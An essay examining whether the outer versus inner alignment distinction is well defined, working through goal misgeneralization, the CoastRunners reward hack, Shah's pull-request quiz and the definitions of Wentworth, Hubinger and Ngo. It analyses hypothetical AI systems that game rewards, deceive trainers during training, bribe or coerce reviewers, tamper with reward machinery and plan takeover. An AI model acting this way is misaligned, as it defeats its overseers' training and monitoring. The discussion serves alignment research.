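# Whether the split between outer and inner alignment is well defined for real training setups

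## What outer and inner alignment mean, and why experts sort the same failure differently

AI safety researchers use the terms outer and inner alignment to distinguish two places where the training of a machine-learning system can go wrong. Outer alignment is the match between what training rewards and what the designers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained model pursues and the goal its designers meant training to teach. The distinction seems useful for diagnosing a model that misbehaves, because an outer fault suggests correcting the reward, while an inner fault suggests changing the range of training situations or the training method. But it can only help with diagnosis if people who know the same facts sort the same failure the same way, and experienced researchers have not always done so.

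### How training settles on a model

Engineers train a modern machine-learning system instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They supply a specification, which marks behaviour as good or bad, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its behaviour scores well. In supervised learning, the specification is a set of labelled examples and a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward. The model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps situations to actions.

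The training distribution consists of the situations that occur in training, with their frequencies. The deployment distribution consists of those that occur in use, and the two can differ a good deal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting problem in simple mathematical terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Let θ stand for the numbers inside the model and f(θ) for the behaviour they produce. Training scores f(θ) on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there but behave differently on later data, and the training score gives no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the model's random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A preference for simple solutions is the usual example.

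*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A rule that paid 1 for reaching anything red would have given the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects, and its training record is compatible with both.

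### The 2019 definitions and how they spread

The maze example comes from the paper that introduced the two terms, where they have narrower meanings than in most current usage. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The learning algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of the model. They call it the base optimizer, and they call its criterion, the loss or reward, the base objective. Sometimes the model it finds is also an optimizer, for instance a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks one. That model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, one level down), and its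 internal criterion is the mesa-objective.

On these definitions, outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. A model that does no internal search has no mesa-objective, so the question of its inner alignment doesn't arise. Whether a model searches depends on its internal algorithm, which behaviour alone does not reveal. In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization* expected this to be hard to check, since researchers could see little of what neural networks compute and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. It also judged that the systems of the day produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, so "inner misalignment", read strictly, referred to a possible future problem.

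Later writers mostly dropped the condition. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, applied both terms to any policy trained by reinforcement learning and suggested extending them to other kinds of training. Shah and colleagues did not require internal search in their work on goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They noted that people often use "outer" for problems of incorrect feedback and "inner" for problems of feedback that is consistent with several goals. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, includes both usages on the same page. It first defines inner alignment as whether any AI system robustly fulfils its given objective, then gives the 2019 version as the more formal definition.

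The broad usage has since become common. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) link "outer" to misspecified goals and "inner" to misgeneralized ones, and note that one system can have both problems. Another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), treats goal misgeneralization as the form the inner alignment problem takes. Hubinger, who was first author on the 2019 paper, now uses the terms more loosely too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes inner alignment as ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways, and outer alignment as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.

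Some disagreements are therefore only about vocabulary. One person can deny that a chatbot is inner misaligned because nobody has found a search process inside it, while another can call it inner misaligned because it behaves badly in new situations. Both can cite the same paper. The more persistent disagreements are among people who all accept the broad sense of the term, for which researchers have proposed several rival definitions.

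### Failures of capability and failures of goal

A model that does badly in a new situation may have stopped working, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. In training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

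The experimenters then tested two changes. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always makes its visits in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed its new guide and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe its own rewards and so had the information it needed to change course. The flipped view caused a failure of capability, while the anti-expert exposed a failure of goal, although the designers had only ever rewarded visits in the correct order.

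To make the distinction usable, the paper counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some brief extra training, gets it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in a new situation, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally. The paper calls its definition of capability provisional, and whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends heavily on how much tuning is allowed.

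Failures of capability and failures of goal call for different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of which outcomes earn reward. A more accurate model of the world reduces blunders, but if the model of reward is biased, the same improvement makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong thing. The two kinds of failure are harder to separate outside the laboratory, where, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes, a wrong goal may often show up as a failure of capability. An evaluator has to work out which kind occurred before asking whether a failure is outer or inner, because that question concerns only competent behaviour that nobody wanted.

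### A boat race that almost nobody disputes

Some failures are easy to sort. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

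The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. This is specification gaming, because the agent earned high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Many recent authors call it reward hacking, and the boat is still the standard example. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk by Laidlaw (2025), opens with it.

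The case is clear because the fault is visible in training. A program computed the reward, and the unwanted behaviour repeatedly earned it, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on guesses about new situations or the agent's real goal. The diagnosis also suggests remedies. OpenAI proposed letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The usual clear example of inner misalignment is CoinRun, a game in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

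### The pull-request quiz

In January 2023 Rohin Shah, first author of the goal misgeneralization paper, published a short quiz about less obvious failures. It concerns an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a programmer reviews and, if satisfied, merges.

In Scenario 1 the system writes its pull requests from conversations in which people explain what they need. Human programmers check whether each request is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system receives a reward. The programmers never misjudge a request during training. After deployment the system builds human farms, where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

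In Scenario 2, the training is the same and the programmers again judge every pull request correctly, but this time the story includes the system's reasons. The system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah had put both scenarios to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority classed Scenario 1 as outer misalignment, and almost everyone classed Scenario 2 as inner misalignment.

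These answers are inconsistent, because Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information. Scenario 1 leaves the system's motives open, and the deceptive plan in Scenario 2 is one possibility. Anyone who thinks the deceptive version is clearly inner should call the open version either inner or ambiguous. The inconsistency can't come only from different people giving different answers. Shah published no exact tally, but if six people in ten had said "outer" to Scenario 1 and nine in ten "inner" to Scenario 2, at least five in ten would have said both. Most of the quiz group also disagreed with how Shah and colleagues had earlier classified a story very similar to Scenario 1. In that story, a code-writing system wants people to click "merge", so it steals billions of dollars and bribes them to do so. Shah and colleagues presented this as goal misgeneralization, which is an inner failure, but most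 of the group did not classify Scenario 1 as inner.

Shah looked for habits of thought that could produce the pattern, and the best explanation is that people respond to what the description emphasizes. They say "outer" for Scenario 1, which focuses on the training process, and "inner" for Scenario 2, which focuses on the model's thinking. But this habit doesn't work as a way of sorting failures, because most failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a bad model whose thinking led to the harm.

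People may instead say "inner" whenever a model knowingly deceives someone and "outer" otherwise. That explanation fits less well, because Scenario 1 does not rule out deception, so people using this rule should have found it ambiguous. Or perhaps the respondents assumed, as people do in ordinary conversation, that Shah had mentioned everything relevant, and so concluded that Scenario 1 involved no deception. Shah found this plausible but bet against it, because people routinely describe what an AI system does without saying how it reasons.

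Under the last explanation, the respondents would have been consistent. Given only Scenario 1, they might have thought deception so unlikely that they rounded "99 percent likely to be outer" up to "outer". Shah doubted this too, because he expected most researchers to find the deceptive story reasonably likely. One reader replied that they had reasoned roughly this way, but with much less than 99 percent confidence.

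The quiz was small and informal. Shah noted that people changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the scenarios, and he was much less sure that researchers remain confused when they have time to think. The quiz therefore shows that quick verdicts are unreliable, even from people who work on the subject full time, but not that a careful definition would fail.

### Two tests and the choices behind them

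A split between outer and inner alignment is well defined if the full facts of a training run determine a single classification for each failure. It is useful if that classification suggests how to fix the failure. Sorting failures by the day of the week they occurred, for example, would be well defined but not useful, because the day doesn't suggest a fix.

Experts may disagree about how to classify a failure because they lack facts about the training or because the terms are vague, and only vague terms would show that the split is poorly defined. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so the feedback fit "give an informative answer" as well as it fit the intended goal. But the people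 who labelled the training data were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Checking the labels would remove much of this uncertainty.

The pull-request system is harder to classify, because even a full account of its training doesn't settle whether the failure is outer or inner. The answer depends first on where the reward must be correct. Inside the farms the captives do click "merge", so if the reward is the click, the system is earning plenty of it and the reward is a bad one. If the reward only has to judge correctly in training, it was fine. The answer also depends on whether missing data counts as a fault in the specification. The system never had a chance to coerce anyone during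 training, so no feedback marked coercion as bad. One can attribute the failure to the designers' omission or to how the model generalized without that feedback.

Real feedback is rarely as flawless as the quiz assumes. If the programmers had approved a few worthless pull requests and the model had also generalized badly from the good ones, classifying the failure would require some way to say how much each contributed. The classification also depends on whether good feedback must take the system's reasons into account. In Scenario 2, the programmers rewarded useful work that the system had produced in order to deceive them. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, they made no mistake and the failure is inner. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, they made a mistake every time they clicked "merge", and the scenario that almost everyone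 called inner is a failure of outer alignment.

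## Choosing the situations in which the reward must be correct

The pull-request quiz left open which situations a reward must be correct in, and alignment researchers have given at least four answers. Several of these answers appear in the discussion under John Wentworth's 2020 post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, where participants repeatedly found that they were using different conditions for “outer alignment”.

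### Four definitions

We can show how the answers differ with some notation. Let R be the reward function, T the training distribution and U the deployment distribution. Let J(π, T) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under R in situations from T, and J(π, U) the same average over U. Let Opt(T) and Opt(U) be the sets of policies that maximize J(π, T) and J(π, U), respectively. By one standard, from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), an agent behaves well if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

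The weakest requirement is that R be correct in training, meaning that every policy in Opt(T) behaves well on T. Shah and colleagues rely on this standard when they describe goal misgeneralization as happening despite correct feedback during training, and a commenter on Wentworth's post stated it explicitly in similar terms. On this *training-only* definition, inner alignment means that the trained model behaves well on U. The commenter noted the odd consequence that inner alignment is then all anyone ultimately needs, and outer alignment matters only because it helps achieve inner alignment.

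Hubinger set a stricter condition in the same discussion. He called R outer aligned if every model that is optimal under R, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. By unlimited data he meant all the training and deployment data, so that no input in deployment is new to the model. Nobody could arrange this, but the condition is meant to exclude the effects of inductive bias. A model trained on every input doesn't have to generalize to new ones, so only R can be at fault if it misbehaves.

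Wentworth objected that data covering every situation doesn't determine what is optimal, because that also depends on how often each situation occurs. His example was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so unlimited data would include the same scan many times with different labels. Suppose that 40 percent of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training hospitals, and 60 percent in the hospitals that later use the system. The best yes-or-no answer is "no" on the training data and "yes" on the deployment data, and on a pool of both it depends on the mixture. Hubinger thought frequencies shouldn't matter in supervised learning, where he was requiring optimal performance on every data point. For reinforcement learning, he proposed that the policy be optimal in the deployment MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision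 process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in terms of its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and the reward.) With that change, the *unlimited-data* definition requires every policy in Opt(U) to behave well on U. The broad version of inner alignment he offered alongside it concerns whether the model that training actually produces behaves well according to R.

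Under Wentworth's own *transfer* definition, training is outer aligned only if every policy in Opt(T), the set of policies optimal on T, behaves well on U. This includes policies that training never produces. A commenter gave an example in which every training input is tagged with a 0 and every deployment input with a 1. A policy that behaves well only when it sees a 0 is optimal in training, so the tags alone create an outer failure. Wentworth went on to prove that, under this definition, inner failures are possible only where training fails to optimize fully.

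Ngo's first framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the *re-scoring* definition, starts from an observed failure instead of from the reward function. A trained model is placed in a new environment, without further training, and does something competent and unwanted. The failure is outer if the original reward function gives this behaviour high reward, and inner if it gives it low reward.

### Lava and red exits

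Three small cases show how far the definitions diverge. One comes from earlier research on reward design. An agent moves around a gridworld, a board of squares. Its reward is sensible for every kind of terrain in training, but it also gives +100 for stepping on lava, which appears only in deployment. Once deployed, the agent walks into lava whenever it can. A commenter under Wentworth's post used this case to ask what "unlimited data" covers. If it covered only training situations, the reward would be outer aligned, and the agent would be inner aligned because it earns plenty of reward. Walking into the lava would then be neither an outer nor an inner alignment failure.

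Another commenter described two versions of a maze much like the red-door maze of Hubinger and colleagues, where every exit in training is red. One version gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and the other gives a reward of 1 for touching something red. In both, the deployed agent passes blue exits and heads for red objects.

| Definition | +100 for lava | Reward for reaching the exit | Reward for touching red |
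|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only | inner | inner | inner |
| Unlimited-data | outer | inner | outer |
| Transfer | outer | outer | outer |
| Re-scoring | outer | inner | outer |

Under the training-only definition, all three failures are inner, because no reward favoured bad behaviour in training. Under the transfer definition, all three are outer, because in each case at least one policy, the one the engineers got, does perfectly in training and badly in deployment. The unlimited-data and re-scoring definitions class the maze with a reward for reaching the exit as an inner failure and the maze with a reward for touching red as an outer one. If the data included blue exits, the exit reward would favour agents that go to exits, and the agent that chases red objects would earn little. The reward for touching red would still favour that agent.

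If every red object in the training mazes is an exit and the two runs use the same random numbers, the learning algorithm receives the same reward at every step in both runs and produces the same model. The unlimited-data and re-scoring definitions still give the model's failure two different labels, depending on how the reward rule would score mazes that were not used in training.

The commenter who proposed the mazes labelled them this way, but then gave a paraphrase that doesn't fit the labels. They wrote that in an outer failure training generally can't end in an aligned model, whereas in an inner failure some optimal model is aligned but the data push training towards another. When every training exit is red, an agent that goes to exits is also optimal under the reward for touching red, so both mazes are inner failures by the paraphrase. The slip is easy to make because "what this reward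 would train" is about a run with different data, even though it looks like a fact about the actual run.

Part of the dispute over the mazes is only about names. Wentworth agreed that his condition splits into two requirements. The first is that R gives good policies high reward in deployment, and the second, which he called robustness, is that policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. The reward for reaching the exit fails only the second. The reward for touching red also fails the first, since an agent that goes to blue exits gets no reward. By treating robustness separately, Wentworth can distinguish the mazes in the same way as Hubinger. He later added to his post that the definitions he had been arguing against were a reasonable way to divide the subject, though he still found the names misleading.

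The unlimited-data and re-scoring definitions agree on all three cases, but they can differ on others. Suppose the reward for reaching the exit also gave +100 for lava, and the deployed agent ignored the lava and went for red objects. The reward is flawed because the policy that maximizes it would seek out lava. But the agent's failure had nothing to do with that flaw and received almost no reward, so re-scoring classifies it as inner. Under the unlimited-data definition, the reward is outer misaligned and the model is inner misaligned, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two to blame for the failure.

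A flawed reward and a failure to learn it can also cancel out. An agent trained on the reward for touching red might happen to learn to go to exits instead. It would then earn little reward under R in deployment, while doing what the designers want. Ngo doesn't count such an agent as inner misaligned, because his definition covers only unwanted behaviour. He points out that without that condition, a policy could be inner misaligned but aligned with human values overall. He calls this a choice about definitions, which seems right, but under his definition low reward alone doesn't establish an inner failure.

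### What goal misgeneralization requires of the reward

Many writers equate goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment. Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization mostly assume an answer to the question of which situations the reward must be correct in, rather than settling it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns to maximize R and then enters a changed environment. Its goal misgeneralizes if it gets low reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took:

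p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over the candidate functions with prior weights η. p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from a "device", a rule that maps situations to actions without pursuing a goal, averaged over candidate rules. A policy's goal misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces. The formula gave sensible results in a gridworld small enough to compute both sums, but Langosco and colleagues say that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

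The formula does not require R to be correct. Langosco and colleagues call R the "intended objective", but mathematically it is just the training reward. The agent that learned to reach exits from a reward for touching red does exactly what its designers hoped for, but by this definition its goal has misgeneralized, because its test reward is low and it is plainly pursuing something. The goal of the agent in the lava has not misgeneralized, because its reward is high. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, where a model's unintended behaviour scores well, but they add that a designer's proxy which works in training and fails elsewhere can produce similar failures.

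Shah and colleagues give two versions of the definition of goal misgeneralization. The informal one requires correct feedback during training, and the formal one adds in parentheses that the scoring function gives the intended goal. The two give the same result when the scoring function expresses what the designers want, but different results for the agent rewarded for touching red. On the informal version, the agent's goal has misgeneralized, because the feedback in training was correct and the agent now competently pursues an unwanted goal. On the formal version, the "intended goal" is touching red, which the agent achieves, so its goal has not misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues were using the informal version when they left InstructGPT's shoplifting advice undecided, because they thought the answer depended on which responses the labellers would have preferred in training.

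Another difference between the two papers is that Shah and colleagues require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, and Langosco and colleagues do not. If an agent couldn't recognize a blue exit even after some extra tuning, Shah and colleagues would count its trips to the red objects as a capability failure, but they could still be goal misgeneralization for Langosco and colleagues. A report of goal misgeneralization therefore doesn't by itself establish that the reward was correct anywhere outside training.

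### Reward values that training never used

The pair of mazes suggests an objection to any definition that considers rewards outside the training distribution. A reward value affects a model only if the learning algorithm uses it. If the agent never receives the +100 for lava during training, changing it to −100 doesn't change the model, so the +100 can't explain why the agent walks into lava. An engineer who corrects the reward because the failure is labeled "outer" will end up with the same agent.

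Turner (2022) builds a general view on this point in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes the network through its updates and needn't look like the finished statue. He cites an earlier remark by Ngo that an objective function is powerful because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, not because it defines them. Ngo's next attempt at a definition, numbered 1.5, follows the same reasoning. No training takes place in the test environment, so a failure there must be caused by the rewards from training and the way the policy generalizes.

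The objection is correct about a finished training run, with one exception. Some agents learn from a reward function R and also use it to plan, by working out which actions it would reward. For these agents, the +100 is a direct cause of the walk into the lava, even if no lava had appeared before.

But people also ask whether a reward is correct in order to decide what to do next, and the unused values matter for that decision. Suppose the engineers notice the trips to red objects and add mazes with blue exits to the training data. The new data will correct the agent if the reward is for reaching the exit, but will entrench the mistake if the reward is for touching red. The commenter who proposed the mazes defended the split because it helps people decide whether to change the objective or the data, though they admitted that changing the objective is sometimes easier even when the problem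 is in the data. The algorithm will also use those values if a model keeps learning in deployment, as Ngo expects very capable systems to do.

Operators can also use a reward function to detect misbehavior after training. An operator who watched the exit reward in the new mazes would see it fall, while the reward for touching red would stay high. Monitoring for low reward would have caught the agent that followed the anti-expert, but not the boat in CoastRunners. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models to detect goal misgeneralization, ideally before it becomes catastrophic, and Ngo mentions evaluations meant to shut down systems that misbehave. Monitoring reward is only as reliable as the reward's values in situations that training left out.

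An unlimited-data or re-scoring label is best treated as a forecast of what the reward function would teach or reveal if applied to new situations. If an incident report calls the walk into lava "outer misalignment", the label is correct in that the reward needs fixing, but readers could wrongly conclude that fixing it is enough. The engineers must also put lava into the training data or change how the agent generalizes.

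### When people give the reward

This kind of forecast requires knowing what reward R would give in a situation that never arose. If R is a program that recognizes exits, someone can run it on the new maze. If people give the reward, someone has to choose who would judge, what they would know and what pressure they would be under.

In a story by Shah and colleagues, an AI system bribes people to click "merge" on pull requests. During training, programmers had compared pairs of pull requests, and the company had used their comparisons to train a reward model, a network whose scores then guided the system's own training. Suppose the pull requests merged through bribery are worthless. The bribed people still click "merge", which suggests that the reward is high and the failure is outer. If the reward model still works on such code, it gives the requests a low score, which makes the failure inner.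 Unbribed programmers who knew the whole story would also reject them, but unbribed programmers who saw only a tidy, well-commented request might approve it, which would again suggest an outer failure. People can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the failure is outer or inner, because the events don't determine which of these evaluations counts as the reward function.

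Ngo acknowledged this weakness in his definition. Re-scoring works when the new environment resembles the old one or when the reward function is very general. But he thinks the most worrying failures come from policies that remain competent in very different environments, where even human evaluators could extend the original reward in many reasonable ways. A contributor to the discussion of *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* similarly notes that a process for giving reward may be totally inapplicable to novel circumstances, but sets the issue aside. It can't be set aside under the unlimited-data definition, because whether R is outer aligned has no answer unless R has a value in every situation that could arise in deployment.

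A reward model doesn't avoid the problem, even though it returns a number for any input. Far from the examples it learned from, that number is an extrapolation from human judgement and may be a poor one. Someone still has to decide whether R is the network or the people whose judgements it imitates.

The training-only definition covers only situations that occurred in training, so it needs fewer counterfactuals. It still needs some, because a policy could have acted differently in those situations. Perhaps the programmers would have approved a pull request with a well-hidden security hole if the system had written one. Then a policy that plants such holes would get as much reward as an honest one, and Opt(T) would contain a policy that behaves badly. "Correct feedback during training" may mean that the programmers judged the actual pull requests correctly, or that they would have judged any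 pull request correctly. The quiz stipulates only the first.

### Training data that depends on the policy

In supervised learning, engineers usually fix T when they collect the data. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine which situations it encounters. Langosco and colleagues note that each policy update therefore shifts the training distribution.

This makes it unclear what "never appears in training" means. Suppose the training boards do have lava, but only in a far corner, and the agent sees only nearby squares and never wanders that way. If T means the training environment, the policies in Opt(T) go straight to the corner, because +100 is more than they can get anywhere else on the board. The reward is then incorrect in training, and the failure is outer even on the training-only definition. If T means the agent's experience, which is the same as it would have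 been on boards without lava, the failure is inner, as before. Shah and colleagues take T to be the experience, because they count as training data only the inputs for which the algorithm calculates losses and gradients. This keeps the label close to the causes of the model's behaviour, but it also means that a reward can count as correct only because the agent explored too poorly to reach the states where it is wrong.

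The boundary between training and deployment can move too. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learns continuously, with no separate deployment, so they treat everything up to a given moment as training data. While the agent is bad at chopping, chopping faster always earns more reward, and when it becomes good at it, it usually destroys the forest. Relative to the training data up to that point, the bare landscape is a new situation and the agent's goal has misgeneralized. Some time later, the same bare landscape is in the training data, and the agent is learning restraint from it. For a system that never stops learning, the classification of a failure therefore depends on which moment we treat as the end of training.

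Deployment raises the same difficulty for the unlimited-data definition. One version of that definition, in the discussion under Wentworth's post, refers to the MDP that the model "will actually encounter". But what a model encounters depends on what it does. For example, it encounters human farms only if it builds them. The pull-request reward therefore passes if U contains only the situations that a well-behaved policy would reach, but may fail if U contains those that the actual system reached. The way to avoid this circularity is to include every state that any policy could bring about. R then has to be right about farms, bribes and anything else a capable system could produce, which is a lot to require of a reward for useful code.

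### Tampering with the reward

A capable system might also interfere with the reward directly, for instance by hacking the computer that calculates it. "The reward for this behaviour" could then mean the signal after the hack, which is high, or the score the original function would give, which might be very low. The failure counts as outer if we use the hacked signal and inner if we use the original function. Ngo thinks neither label is quite right and puts tampering failures in a third category.

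He did not expect tampering to be a key reason why models acquire bad goals. In 2022 he argued that interfering with the physical machinery of reward is a complicated strategy, which an agent would probably attempt only if it was already misaligned. He allowed one exception, in which an agent learns during training to manipulate its supervisors. This could be called tampering, but he thought it was similar enough to other misbehaviour that "outer" and "inner" were adequate categories for most purposes. The exception covers many of the cases that people argue about. The captives in the farms and the programmers who take bribes are both manipulated supervisors, so classifying their cases as outer or inner again requires choosing between the click and the judgement behind it.

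The unlimited-data definition requires a similar decision about what R is. If R is an abstract function of what happens in the world, hacking the computer doesn't change the value R assigns to hacking. A reward function that assigns hacking a low value can be outer aligned, and a model that hacks anyway is an inner alignment failure. If R is the number that reaches the learning algorithm, the highest-reward policy is to seize the computer and enter the largest number it can store. Almost any reward would then be outer misaligned, provided the agent could reach the computer that delivers the reward.

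The same kind of dispute can arise over what counts as the model's output. A commenter under Wentworth's post imagined a model that returns the correct, safe answer to every input but hacks the machine it runs on while computing the answer. The reply was that one can define the output to include such effects. That definition is consistent, but a reward function that used it would have to score everything that running the model does to the computer, and the programmers who click "merge" see only the code.

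## Deciding whether missing training data is a fault of the specification

The maze agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the exit in every maze, but it learned to chase red objects because it never saw a blue exit in training. This can be described as an incomplete specification or as bad generalization from a sound one. The meaning of "specification" settles which description is right only for some kinds of training. In supervised learning, the labelled examples are part of the specification, so a missing example makes it incomplete. In reinforcement learning, the reward may be a program that would score a blue exit correctly if one appeared, and the designers choose the mazes separately. In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth argued that a bad choice of mazes is also an outer failure.

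### Wentworth's argument

The argument starts from Opt(T), the set of policies that earn the highest average reward in training. The objective is outer aligned if all of these policies are aligned with what the designers want. Suppose training returns a badly behaved policy π. If π is optimal, the objective and its training environment together favour bad behaviour, which is an outer failure. If π is not optimal, some other policy would have scored higher and the learning algorithm failed to find it. So if outer alignment holds, every failure comes from imperfect optimization.

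Wentworth illustrated this with evolution, treating natural selection as the training process and reproductive fitness as its objective. A desire for birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness, because they had no pills, so selection didn't remove it. He classed birth control as an outer failure, a mismatch between fitness in the ancestral environment and fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was always available and presumably reduced fitness slightly, but selection never removed it, so he classed it as an inner failure. One reader replied that it might not have reduced fitness, for instance because it cleared out old sperm cells that would have lowered the quality of a conception. If so, there was no harmful trait for selection to remove, and the example doesn't show an inner failure. The classification of masturbation therefore depends on a small difference in ancestral fitness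 that nobody has measured.

On this view, failures to generalize are not specific to mesa-optimizers. A virus doesn't search for anything, yet one that spreads well among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread badly on the mainland. Mesa-optimizers add a further problem, which is that they may exploit weaknesses in the learning algorithm. Wentworth compared them to gene variants that bias their own inheritance and so persist even when they harm the organism. He concluded that inner alignment is conceptually easy, since full optimization would solve it, but hard in practice, since no real algorithm checks every possible policy.

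The argument holds for an exactly optimal network, but no trained network is exactly optimal, so it helps little in classifying a particular failure. Suppose the agent that chases red objects also sometimes bumps into a wall. A better policy existed, so optimization failed, but fixing the bumps would leave the agent chasing red objects. Wentworth's definition still classifies the maze case as an outer failure. One failure can therefore involve both a bad objective and an imperfect search, and the argument gives no way to determine how much each contributed.

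### The label for deceptive alignment

The disagreement is sharpest over deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects that to help it achieve a different goal later. Wentworth applied the same two cases here. If the deceptive model is optimal in training, an optimal policy is unaligned and the failure is outer. If the model isn't optimal, training produced it because the learning algorithm was imperfect.

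Hubinger classified deception as always an inner alignment failure. He reasoned that a deceptive model has to defect on some input, and if the training data covered every input the model will ever receive, defecting would lower its reward. No deceptive model would then be optimal, so in his view the fault isn't in the objective.

Wentworth and Hubinger used the same short definition, by which an objective is outer aligned if the policies that maximize expected reward are aligned. Wentworth took the expectation over the training distribution and thought the context made this clear. Hubinger said he had meant all data, including deployment. The deceptive model is therefore an outer alignment failure on Wentworth's reading and an inner alignment failure on Hubinger's, although the model, its training and its eventual behaviour are the same.

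Hubinger's "always" also holds only if the reward function would penalize the defection. If a deceptive coding system plants a security hole that the programmers would approve, this policy would not lose reward even if it were trained on every possible input. The reward function then fails Hubinger's test for outer alignment, so the case is an outer alignment failure as well as an inner one.

Wentworth wanted to drop the idea that deceptive alignment is mainly about the inner optimizer, because the same imperfections in training would cause trouble without one. He has a point, since a model with a crude rule to write safe code only before a certain date would fail at the same moment as a planning model that took that date as a sign that training was over. But training examples with later dates would correct the crude rule, whereas the planning model could look for another sign.

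### Ngo's objection and the revised claim

Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition makes practically every failure in deployment an outer alignment failure. Designers can't make training identical to deployment or simulate every dangerous act, and most plausible disaster scenarios involve an AI system gaining abilities it lacked in training. Even if the dangerous situation did occur in training and the behaviour survived, one could still blame the training distribution because the situation made up too small a share of the data.

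Wentworth accepted much of this. He said that if a change of distribution causes the problem, the training procedure or the objective is always at fault. He denied that this sets an impossible standard, because training and deployment can differ as long as the learning method copes with the changes that matter. He gave methods that learn causal structure as an example. On this view, outer alignment is a property of the reward, the data and the architecture together, so a team that learns it has an outer failure still doesn't know which of the three to change.

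Ngo also appealed to usage. He quoted three researchers, Hubinger among them, who all described inner misalignment as something that can appear in deployment after good performance in training. Wentworth answered that his argument didn't depend on the term, and that one could replace "inner alignment" with "silly beans" and reach the same conclusion. He then added a revised version to his post:

(outer alignment) + (no generalization error) + (full optimization) ⇒ alignment

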